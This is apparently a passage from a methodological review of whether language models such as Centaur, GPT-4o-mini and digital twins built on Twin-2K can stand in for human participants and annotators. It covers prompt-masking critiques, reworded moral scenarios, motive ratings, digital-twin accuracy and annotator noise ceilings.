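| Study | Models tested | Experiments | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Zhu | Centaur | 4 | Task information or past choices removed |
| Liu and Ding | Centaur | 4 | Instructions removed or replaced, or everything removed except the choices |
| Oh and Gobet | Eight smaller models | 27 | Instructions removed, content masked, or only the choices and permitted keys kept |

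Oh and Gobet ran these conditions on 32 experiments and excluded five whose answers had no fixed set of options, leaving 27. Average retention fell at every step for all eight models. The smaller models also did well with past choices alone on the two experiments where Xie and Zhu had found that past choices were enough, but those two were not typical of the 27.

This shows that the smaller models don't generally ignore what participants saw, but it doesn't show how much they normally rely on past choices. A model that only lost information should predict as well as the remaining information allows, which is at worst as well as guessing evenly among the options. These models did worse than even guessing, so they were making confident predictions that were wrong. They had never trained on a text in which someone wins "some points" for choosing "a shape", and the unfamiliar wording may have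 caused these errors.

Paraphrase baselines address a similar problem. A tester could replace each stimulus and each piece of feedback with one from a different trial, so that the text still looked normal but no longer matched the choices. A tester could also train a new model on masked prompts to measure how well past choices alone predict the next one. If that model came close to the full score, most of the accuracy could come from past choices, even in models that fail when the stimuli are missing.

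### Shuffling the trials

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials and checked whether the prediction for the next one changed. In one experiment, participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers had drawn each set independently, so the order of the trials should carry no information. The trained models' predictions hardly changed over 50 shuffles, which is good evidence that the models don't simply continue the latest pattern, at least on that task.

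The second experiment asked participants to choose between money now and more money later, with each offer depending on the previous answer. The predictions did change when the trials were shuffled. Oh and Gobet count this change as correct, because shuffling creates a sequence that the experiment could never have produced. But if a person's patience is stable, a list of the offers they accepted and refused is equally informative in any order. A surrogate that responds to the order may be picking up a real effect of earlier offers on later choices, or relying on a pattern that people do not follow. Telling these apart would require data from people who saw the offers in a different order.

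### From smaller models to Centaur

On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models tested with masked prompts scored between 0.509 and 0.537. Centaur scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet ran it themselves. Since the models have the same training data and nearly the same accuracy, they might well use the same information.

Equal held-out accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion, though, and these models did differ on unfamiliar material. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones did clearly better, so size evidently affects something that the familiar experiments don't reveal. Centaur is five times larger than the largest of them, and the team trained it with a different technical set-up. It might make more use of the stimuli than they do, or better use of past choices.

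To find out, someone would need to run the masked prompts on Centaur itself. Both the model and Oh and Gobet's code are publicly available. Until then, Oh and Gobet's results make the broad version of the shortcut claim unlikely for models trained in this way, but the direct evidence about Centaur still comes from Xie and Zhu and from Liu and Ding.

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either critique. Their original paper comes closest to an answer in the runs where Centaur had no human choices to copy. Binz answered Oh and Gobet's questions about how the team had evaluated Centaur. Zhu, Binz and many others have since co-authored a 2026 paper that uses a larger collection of experiments called Psych-201.

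### Assumed and measured responses

None of the three studies that altered Centaur-style prompts gave the altered prompts to people. They scored the models' new predictions against choices people had made under the original instructions. Such a test can show what a surrogate uses, because if hiding the stimuli changes its predictions, it was using them. But to call the surrogate unfaithful, a researcher also has to know how people would have responded to the change, and here the researchers assumed the answer.

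Suppose participants in the tree-planting task press J half the time, and Centaur predicts this correctly. Given the order always to press J, Centaur raises its prediction to 55 per cent. If people given the same order would press J 95 per cent of the time, the effect error is 5 − 45 = −40 percentage points, and Centaur has missed a feature that has a large effect on people's choices. If most people would instead treat the order as a mistake and carry on, pressing J 55 per cent of the time, the same prediction has an effect error of zero.

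Liu and Ding's assumption that people would obey is reasonable for an order given clearly at the start. It is much less certain that people would do badly without the instructions, since they could work out most of the task from the feedback. When the prompt contains only a list of letters, people have no task to do. They could still try to guess the next letter, but that would be a different experiment, measuring how well people predict other people.

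The magic-carpet test comes closer to what is needed, because people did the task with the new story. But Binz and colleagues report how well Centaur predicted choices under that story, not whether it predicted any difference the story made. If people chose in much the same way under both stories, a surrogate that ignored the story would still pass the test.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that participants in many of the experiments saw colours, shapes or timed displays, while Centaur reads a written account. Nobody has given people even the original written prompts to check that they respond in the same way.

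A sample prompt in *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of Binz and colleagues' paper, shows why this could matter. Participants in a memory experiment saw six letters, which then disappeared, and had to say whether a given letter had been among them. The sample participant got four of the first eight trials wrong. In the written version the letters stay on the page, so a careful reader would make almost no mistakes. Centaur is right to predict mistakes, because it is meant to imitate people who could no longer see the letters. But anyone who tested people on an edited version of the text would first have to restore the time limit on seeing the letters, or the comparison would mostly measure the difference between remembering and reading.

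This obstacle doesn't arise in experiments that already consist of written questions. Researchers can give people and Centaur the same edited text, as they have done with reworded moral scenarios. The tree-planting task would also be easy to adapt. New participants could read each trial on a screen, half with the original instructions and half with the order to press J. Centaur would then predict each group's choices from the prompt that group had seen.

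## Moral scenarios reworded for people and for language models

Moral judgement was one of the first subjects on which a language model seemed able to replace a pool of people. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 short scenarios that people had already rated for five published studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated .95 with the human averages.

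The team first showed 16 other scenarios to GPT-3.5 as examples, and checked that it had not memorised the ones it was to rate. They cautioned that the result was "just one anecdote". They also suggested that moral judgement may be an easy case, because it depends heavily on whether someone acts on purpose, whether damage follows and whether the victim is vulnerable, all of which are simple to spot in a text. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

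### Shame and shave

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each to greatly alter its meaning. In one, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original did it "to shave him" in the new version, a difference of one letter.

The study recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each person to rate either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. The scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both versions ten times each under the same instructions. Centaur is the version of that Llama model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The study therefore measured how people respond to the edited text, which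 the tests of Centaur's prompts did not.

The table gives the average ratings for five of the scenarios. The last column is the effect error defined in the first section, the surrogate's change minus the annotator's.

| Original → rewording | People | GPT-4o-mini | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 | −3.34 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 | +3.90 |
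| Took a shortcut on → ran on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 | −3.83 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 | −1.65 |
| Copied a classmate's answer sheet → notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 | +0.46 |

For the beard scenario, people's average rating rose by 3.42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.08, so the effect error is 0.08 − 3.42 = −3.34. GPT-4o-mini also rated running a marathon in order to win as slightly worse than cheating in one. Its average did respond to some edits, moving somewhat for the rats and slightly more than people's for the notes. But no rewording changed the sign of its average, whereas eight of the 30 changed the sign of people's, one of them only just.

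The other models did somewhat better. The shift in this table is the average absolute difference between a rater's scores for the two versions of a scenario.

| Rater | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
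| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

A shift of 2.20 is too large to come from chance differences between the two groups of people. About 187 people rated each version, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points.

A surrogate that ignored the edits and gave each rewording the score people had given the original would have reached a correlation of .54 with people's ratings of the rewordings. A correlation of .5 or .6 is therefore less of a success than it may look. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did no better than this surrogate would have. Llama and Centaur did a little better, and Centaur's training on ten million human choices gave it no visible advantage over the model it was made from.

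### Why the originals could not reveal this

The original scenarios describe either clearly bad acts or clearly good ones. People's average ratings lie between −3.49 and −1.96 for the 14 bad acts and between 2.40 and 3.40 for the 16 good acts. A surrogate that gave only two scores, −4 for bad and +4 for good, would correlate .99 with people on these 30 scenarios, as high as any of the four models. It would need to classify shaming an elder as bad, but not to identify what makes it bad. Either the word "shame" or the fact that someone cut off an old man's beard would be enough for that classification.

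This case has the same structure as the weapons example in the first section. In the originals, the beard and the shaming always occur together, so a surrogate may rely on either. Only the rewording, which keeps the beard and removes the shaming, can show which one the surrogate relies on.

Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If every score a model gave were doubled, its correlation with people's scores would not change. A study led by Matthew Grizzard, summarised in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), compared GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. One model used only nine different scores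 across all the situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

The correlation falls on the rewordings partly because people's averages are closer to the middle, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 2.9, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more. But this effect is small. If a model correlated .99 with people on the originals and made errors of the same size on the rewordings, it would still correlate about .95.

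### From four models to language models in general

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models do not simulate human psychology, and advise psychologists not to use them as participants. They reason that training teaches a model to continue texts that look like its training texts. By this reasoning, the model should respond correctly to new scenarios worded like old ones, but is not guaranteed to if their meaning differs.

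The two GPT models fit this account well. Llama and Centaur fit it less well, because their ratings moved more than half as far as people's. Schröder and colleagues tested whether each model's ratings of the originals and rewordings correlated more closely with each other than people's, which correlated at .54. The difference was significant for GPT-3.5 (.89) and GPT-4o-mini (.99), but not for Llama (.80) or Centaur (.83) after a correction for multiple comparisons.

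This doesn't show that the two models responded as people did. With only 30 scenarios, a gap between .54 and .80 is hard to distinguish from chance, and other comparisons did separate the models from people. Each model's correlation with people fell significantly, from .99 to .64 for Llama and to .61 for Centaur. Another test predicted the rating of each rewording from the rating of its original. If people and a model reacted alike on average, one line should fit both, but separate lines fitted significantly better for people and Llama (*p* = .007) and for people and Centaur (*p* = .003).

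The evidence is strong enough to refute Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language, since that claim covers every experiment and a few clear counterexamples are enough. It is not enough to establish a claim about language models in general, because it comes from only four models, all based on systems from 2024 or earlier.

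People also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Their ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93. With an average of −1.35, that is possible only if at least 15 per cent of them rated the campaign above zero. Some may believe that even guilty prisoners deserve release, and others may have misread "rightfully" as "wrongfully", as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07. A surrogate for a divided group should represent the division, but an average cannot show whether the surrogate does so or which people it resembles.

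In the reworded scenarios, one person closes the elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, another rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and a third stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. The instructions told both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that the odd words were not errors. A model's ratings therefore can't be excused as the result of silently correcting a misprint, but it is still unclear what a moral rating of such an act means.

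### The reply of 2026

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this objection and test it in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They asked people how confusing each scenario was. Schröder's rewordings averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals, and people also disagreed more about how to rate the rewordings.

The team then wrote their own rewordings of 72 scenarios from the 2023 study. These changed the amount of harm or help, the vulnerability of the person affected, or whether the act was intentional. The human ratings came from a nationally representative sample of 727 people in the United States. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B.

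The models' ratings correlated .97 to .98 with people's on the originals and .89 to .95 on the rewordings. The correlations for the rewordings are hard to interpret without knowing how much people's ratings moved. If people's ratings of the two versions correlated .90, a model that ignored every edit would also score .90. The size of the errors is better evidence, because a model that ignored the edits would miss by roughly as much as people's ratings moved. The models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the rewordings than on the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. Unless people barely reacted to the rewordings, the models must have predicted most of the change.

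Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. Its responses correlated .53 with people's on Schröder's rewordings and at least .89 on the new ones, so progress in models can't fully explain the difference. Much of it must come from the scenarios or the prompts.

Confusion may be one reason the models made larger errors on Schröder's rewordings than on the originals. Dillion and colleagues measured the difference, then controlled for how confusing people found each version and how much they disagreed about it.

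| Allowing for | Extra error on Schröder's rewordings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and disagreement | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

They point out that the last figure is no longer significant, and attribute the models' poor results largely to unstable human judgements. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the interval in the last row runs from slightly below zero to 1.08 and is therefore compatible with either no gap or the full original gap.

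Noise in the human averages is also too small to explain an extra error of a full point. When the team split the raters of their own scenarios into two halves, the halves' averages differed by 0.23 points. Raters disagreed more about Schröder's rewordings, but only enough to raise that difference by about a fifth.

The models still did worse on scenarios that people found confusing or divisive, so adjusting for disagreement may remove part of the effect under study. When an edit turns a plainly bad act into a doubtful one, people will disagree about the act, and a surrogate that still condemns it will be wrong as a result. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement reflects real controversy as well as noise, and that their result does not rule out that the models perform worse on difficult cases.

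The two sets of rewordings may also test different abilities. Schröder and colleagues kept the wording nearly the same, so a model that relies on resemblance would tend to give the original answer. Dillion and colleagues changed the wording along with the meaning, so resemblance is less likely to mislead a model. Confusion over odd scenarios, such as a mosquito in an elevator, doesn't explain the worst errors in Schröder's study, because running the marathon course is plainly different from taking a shortcut. A decisive test would change only one or two words and leave an ordinary, intelligible scenario.

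The reply offers a practical way to choose such edits. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated .81 with people's ratings, compared with .31 for GPT-3.5. A tester could use such predictions to discard unclear rewordings before paying anyone to rate them. The model that screens the rewordings would need to be different from the surrogate being tested, so that the surrogate doesn't help choose its own test.

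### One-word edits inside smaller models

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Schröder's 30 scenarios on a model released in 2026. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) provide indirect evidence about one-word edits. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and had five people choose the better version of each. They gave the phrases, as sentences to complete, to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including an 8-billion-parameter relative of the Llama that Schröder tested.

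Liga and colleagues located the attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that most affect the models' moral answers, and found that these heads take information from the words that differ between the two versions. When they removed the heads' output, the models' preference for the better version fell by a fifth to a quarter. So even small models from 2024 had some way of responding to a one-word edit. This counts against the idea that language models can only rely on overall resemblance, but it doesn't show that they respond as strongly as people do.

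Schröder's figures are therefore best treated as a record of how four older models behaved. The two GPT models scarcely reacted to edits that reversed people's judgements, and Llama and Centaur reacted about half as much as people did. It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 would do the same on those 30 scenarios, but checking would take only an afternoon because the human ratings are public.

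### The same verdict for different reasons

All these studies use a single rating of each act. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) also asked why the person had acted. In their scenario, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatment that patients never received. The scenario has four endings, which work as edits of one another: Dr Bauer says nothing, reports it to the hospital, reports it to a regulator or tells a national newspaper.

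The human ratings came from an earlier study with two separate samples of 125 and 742 people. Each person read one ending and rated Dr Bauer's character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions and collected 200 responses to each ending. They gave the models ages, genders and student status to match each sample. The table shows how the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer spoke up in any way instead of staying silent. The human figures are from the smaller sample.

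| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

DeepSeek-V3 is an excellent surrogate for people's ratings of character, with an effect error of 1.12 − 1.23 = −0.11, but its effect error for the wish to help others is +1.75. People rated a physician who spoke up as more dutiful than one who stayed silent and somewhat more hostile to the colleague, but no more helpful. Every model rated the physician who spoke up higher on the wish to help, and every model's increase in hostility ratings was smaller than people's.

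The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of Dr Bauer's character across the four endings, with correlations of .90 to .95 in the smaller sample. However, a correlation across only four averages is a weak test. A small Llama model scored .92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost the same, at 4.09 and 4.08.

If a surrogate gives the right verdicts on these four endings, its errors about motives matter only when it is used on other endings. People who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer also tended to rate Dr Bauer's character lower, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. A surrogate with the right verdicts on the four endings could therefore be wrong about a new ending in which Dr Bauer has resented the colleague for years and reports the fraud out of spite.

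Nobody has tried that ending, and the link is a correlation between ratings that people gave at the same sitting, so it doesn't prove that perceived hostility lowers the verdict. The link is also weak. In the human data, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, so even an ending that raised perceived hostility by two points should lower the rating by less than 0.3. Detecting a change that small would take a large panel of raters, unless a stated motive affects the rating more than one that readers have to guess.

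## Models of individual people: digital twins and annotator-specific models

The studies of moral scenarios compared language models with averages over many people, and a surrogate can match an average without predicting any individual's responses. Randomly shuffling its predictions among the people would leave every average unchanged but assign almost every prediction to the wrong person. Modeling a single rater, such as one of the 123 people in the DICES dataset, therefore requires a test of individual responses.

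### Showing a person one version or both

A model of one person *i* should predict how an edit changes that person's label, *a*ᵢ(*x*′) − *a*ᵢ(*x*). Measuring this change requires the person to label both the original *x* and the edited version *x*′. But a rater who labeled the original a minute ago may remember it, and then repeat the old label to seem consistent, or notice the edit and guess what the tester is looking for. Showing a rater only one version avoids this problem, but then the tester can't measure the change in that rater's label.

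| Design | What each person sees | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions with a delay | The original, then the edited version weeks later | That person's change on that item, mixed with inconsistency and any lingering memory |
| Random assignment of people | One version, picked by chance | The average change over the group |
| Random assignment of items | Many different items, some of them edited, each shown once | That person's average response to a feature |
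| Repeated items | The same version twice, with a delay | How often that person repeats a label |

Randomly assigning people to label either the original or the edited text gives the average effect of the edit, but little information about individuals. Suppose 60 per cent of one group call the original text unsafe, and 30 per cent of another group call the edited text unsafe. The average effect is a fall of 30 points, but the share of people whose own label would change from unsafe to safe could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, another 30 per cent would change from safe to unsafe.

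Randomly choosing which texts to edit suits a rater who is willing to label many of them. A tester could remove the weapon from a random 50 of 100 texts and compare how often the rater labels the edited and unedited texts "unsafe". The difference has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so the test would detect a large effect of weapons on the rater's labels but not a small one. It would not show how the rater responds to any single edit.

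### What an inconsistent rater does to the test

If a person labelling texts as safe or unsafe gives the same label 85 per cent of the time when shown a text again, their label will change on 15 per cent of texts even without an edit. A surrogate that correctly predicts no change will be marked wrong on those texts.

Subtracting 15 points from the flip rate after an edit doesn't fully correct for this, because inconsistency also hides some real flips. If *r* is the flip rate on unedited texts and the rater is equally inconsistent on every text, then:

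share of real flips = (observed flip rate − *r*) ÷ (1 − 2*r*)

If 36 per cent of labels flip after the edit, the share of real flips is 0.21 ÷ 0.70, or 30 per cent, not the 21 per cent that subtraction gives. About three in ten of the observed flips are noise, and a single pair of labels does not show which ones. The test also needs a paraphrase baseline.

The rater's inconsistency also sets the noise ceiling, as it did for Hoffman's judges. The rater's labels repeat 85 per cent of the time, but the ceiling may be higher. If the rater is equally inconsistent on every text, they give their usual label about 92 per cent of the time (0.92² + 0.08² is roughly 0.85), and a surrogate that always predicts the usual label will be right equally often. If instead the rater is certain about 70 per cent of texts and chooses between the two labels at random on the rest, labels still repeat 85 per cent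 of the time, but no surrogate can beat 85 per cent. Showing the rater some texts three or four times would help distinguish these cases.

Averages have a much higher ceiling. If *ρ*₁ is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of an average of *n* raters is:

*ρ*ₙ = *nρ*₁ ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*₁]

A model's correlation with that average can be at most the square root of *ρ*ₙ. In *SCRIBE* (2026), averages of eight ratings had reliabilities between .72 and .84, so the maximum correlation is between .85 and .92. The formula for *ρ*ₙ gives single raters a reliability of .24 to .40, so a model that predicted the true average of every item would correlate only .49 to .63 with one person's ratings. A model of that person could do better by learning how they differ from the rest, but only to the extent that they rate consistently.

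### How often annotators repeat themselves

Researchers seldom measure how consistent annotators are with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, reported having annotators label the same items again. One reason is that repeat labeling takes time and costs money, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out.

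Published figures for how well annotators agree with themselves vary widely with the task. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who labelled the topics of news articles twice scored about 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.93. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who judged the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale repeated their exact overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and were never more than a point away. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) reports self-agreement on errors in descriptions of video clips. It ranges from 0.19 to 0.66 depending on the kind of error, where 0 is again chance.

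An annotator can be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, repeating the task three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's agreement with their own earlier work was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments begin but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the lower agreement. The study covers only one reader of unusual texts, but it shows why a tester should measure the ceiling for the exact judgement the surrogate is meant to predict.

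Not all changes are random. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-scored 250 texts. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (.68) than with either annotator's own first scores, apparently because both had moved towards a shared view of what "subjective" meant. If everyone sees the original first and the edited version later, this kind of drift will look like an effect of the edit, so half the raters should see the edited version first.

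### Twin-2K

Here, a digital twin is a language model that is given a person's earlier answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The largest public effort to model named individuals is the dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues surveyed 2,058 people in the United States. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. The surveys also included classic experiments on biases in judgement, which a fourth survey repeated about two weeks after the third.

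Accuracy for each question is one minus the distance between two answers, divided by the range of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| ÷ range

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.2% |
| Digital twin (GPT-4.1-mini) | 71.7% |
| The same person's answers in the repeat survey | 81.7% |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. For Twin-2K this gives about 88 per cent, but random guessing would score 72 per cent on the same measure. The twins covered 56 per cent of the distance between guessing and the person's own consistency. Even this figure may overstate how close the twins are to a perfect model, since a perfect model can do better than the person's second attempt.

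Many of the experiments are counterfactual edits, though they are not called that. In one, participants read that an operation had either succeeded or failed, then judged the surgeon's decision to operate. People judged the decision more favourably when the operation had succeeded, but the twins approved of it equally in both cases.

The repeat survey put everyone in the same condition as before, which gives a clean measure of consistency. But nobody who read about the success also judged the failure, so we can't tell from the data how much any one person's judgement depended on the outcome. A pricing task comes closer, because each person decided whether to buy 40 products at randomly chosen prices. Those decisions could give a rough estimate of each person's sensitivity to price, but Toubia and colleagues report only the average demand curves.

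### Funhouse mirrors

Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited the same panel back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news to choosing an employer. A total of 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions, using about 128,000 characters from that person's earlier survey. For comparison, it also answered with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no personal information.

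| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | .001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | .080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | .145 |
| Full survey answers | 0.748 | .197 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They improved correlation more, which measures whether the twins' predictions put people in the right order. If two people rate themselves 2 and 4 and their twins' predictions are 3 and 5, the order is right but each prediction is off by one point, so predicting 3 for both would be just as accurate. The correlation was .080 even without personal information because some people saw different versions of a question.

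A conventional statistical model was trained on the full survey data and up to 650 other people's answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below .29. The survey data may contain little information about such answers, or the answers may be too inconsistent to predict well. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the highest correlation, .232, from GPT-4.1 set to produce less random output.

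The studies that varied what people saw are the closest to an edit test. Here are eight of the comparisons.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on people | Effect on twins |
|---|---|---|
| Reminded people to think about accuracy before sharing news | No reliable effect | Better at sharing true headlines over false ones |
| Gave a luxury product a digital certificate | Valued it more | None |
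| Added an option that made another look better | Chose the other more often | None |
| Made a green energy plan the default | Chose it more often | None |
| Made organ donation the default | None | Strong |
| Revealed whether a person or an AI had an idea | Marked down the AI's ideas | Marked down people's ideas |
| Had people write about gratitude | Felt more grateful | Same direction, but larger |
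| Aimed adverts at a demographic group | Seemed less fair | Seemed less fair |

GPT-4.1's training data surely included the famous effect of defaults on organ donation, and the twins reproduced that effect even though the people they modeled did not. Green energy defaults, tested with a new design, had the opposite result. A surrogate can therefore look better or worse on well-known experiments than it would on new ones.

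Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins stayed close to the answers of a model that had only demographic facts |
| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics |
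| Ideological biases | Twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew more facts and chose the textbook answer more often |

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks, because people's own answers change when they are asked again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic version's and 0.252 from the people's. In the original Twin-2K experiments, a person's second answers differed from their first by about 0.18, so some of the distance between twins and people is probably noise that no twin could remove.

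Hyper-rationality matters most for counterfactual edits. Many experimental effects exist because people are swayed by something that should be irrelevant, such as whether an operation happened to succeed. A twin that reasons too well will miss these effects, even if it gets the person's other opinions right.

### Twelve contrasts and the number of people needed

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) took 12 contrasts, each between two conditions, from the original Twin-2K experiments. Twins and people moved in the same direction in seven contrasts and in opposite directions in four. In the other, the twins gave the same answer in both conditions. Only two of the 12 twin effects were within 25 per cent of the human effect. The table shows seven of the contrasts, with effects in standard deviations.

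| Contrast | People | Twins | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice described as gains or losses | 0.76 | 0.94 | .003 |
| Price to buy or price to sell | 1.68 | 1.35 | .072 |
| 30 or 70 engineers in the group | 0.85 | 3.85 | .033 |
| High or low number mentioned first | 0.93 | 0.12 | −.008 |
| Operation succeeded or failed | 0.49 | −0.02 | .025 |
| Money already spent or not | −0.62 | 0.91 | .000 |
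| Proportions outweighing absolute numbers | 0.22 | −0.04 | .260 |

The very large twin effect for the engineers may be partly due to how little the twins differ from one another, since dividing by a small standard deviation makes an effect look bigger.

For the last column, Wang and colleagues subtracted each condition's average and checked whether twins with unusually high answers belonged to people who also gave unusually high answers. The median over the 12 contrasts was .028. The twins got the effect of gains and losses nearly right but gave no useful information about who would answer above or below the average. For proportions, they gave the most information about individuals but got the sign of the average effect wrong.

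This correlation determines whether twins can save on human participants. Researchers can ask some people, measure how far the twins' answers are from theirs, and use that to correct the twins' answers for everyone else:

estimate = *λ* × (twins' average for the people not asked) + average of (answer − *λ* × twin's answer) for the people asked

The correction removes the twins' average error, and *λ* sets how much weight the twins' answers get. Even with unlimited twins, the share of human answers that researchers could do without is at most the square of the correlation. For the best contrast, that is .260², or 6.7 per cent. Replacing 10 per cent of the participants would require a correlation of about .32, and replacing half would require .71.

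Wang and colleagues then simulated studies that had recruited only 90 per cent of the people they needed. In 500 simulations for each of the 12 contrasts, the twins never made up the shortfall. In simulations of a much smaller study, with 114 of the 128 people needed, they did so 17.8 per cent of the time for the proportions contrast, 3.0 per cent for one other, and 1 per cent or less for the rest. These successes may be partly due to luck, since a small sample can overstate the correlation.

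Personal information should help more with political attitudes, so Wang and colleagues also had six models predict how hostile Democrats and Republicans are to each other and how hostile they think the other side is. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, .222, and the largest estimated saving was 6.9 per cent. Newer models were generally better at reproducing the averages, but not always better at telling individuals apart.

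Twins' ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings within each condition, yet the twins may still fail to predict how a particular person responds to an edit. Suppose some raters are lenient and others strict. If the twins captured only this difference, their ratings would correlate well with people's ratings in both conditions, but they would predict the same change for everyone.

### Models fitted to one annotator

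Annotator-specific models start from a person's past labels instead of a survey. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets that record who gave each label. The algorithms were better at predicting annotators who tended to agree with others. For each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the scale's squared range, or 0.4 on a five-point scale. The number of texts an annotator had labelled made no significant difference to the error.

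Lowmanstone and colleagues see a bias towards popular opinions. This is plausible, because a model that only predicts the group's view will do well on anyone who shares it. But an annotator may disagree with others because of unusual views or carelessness, and a careless annotator has a lower noise ceiling. These causes are hard to tell apart without repeated labels. The result on the number of labels is also only a correlation, since nobody withheld labels from the models to test the effect.

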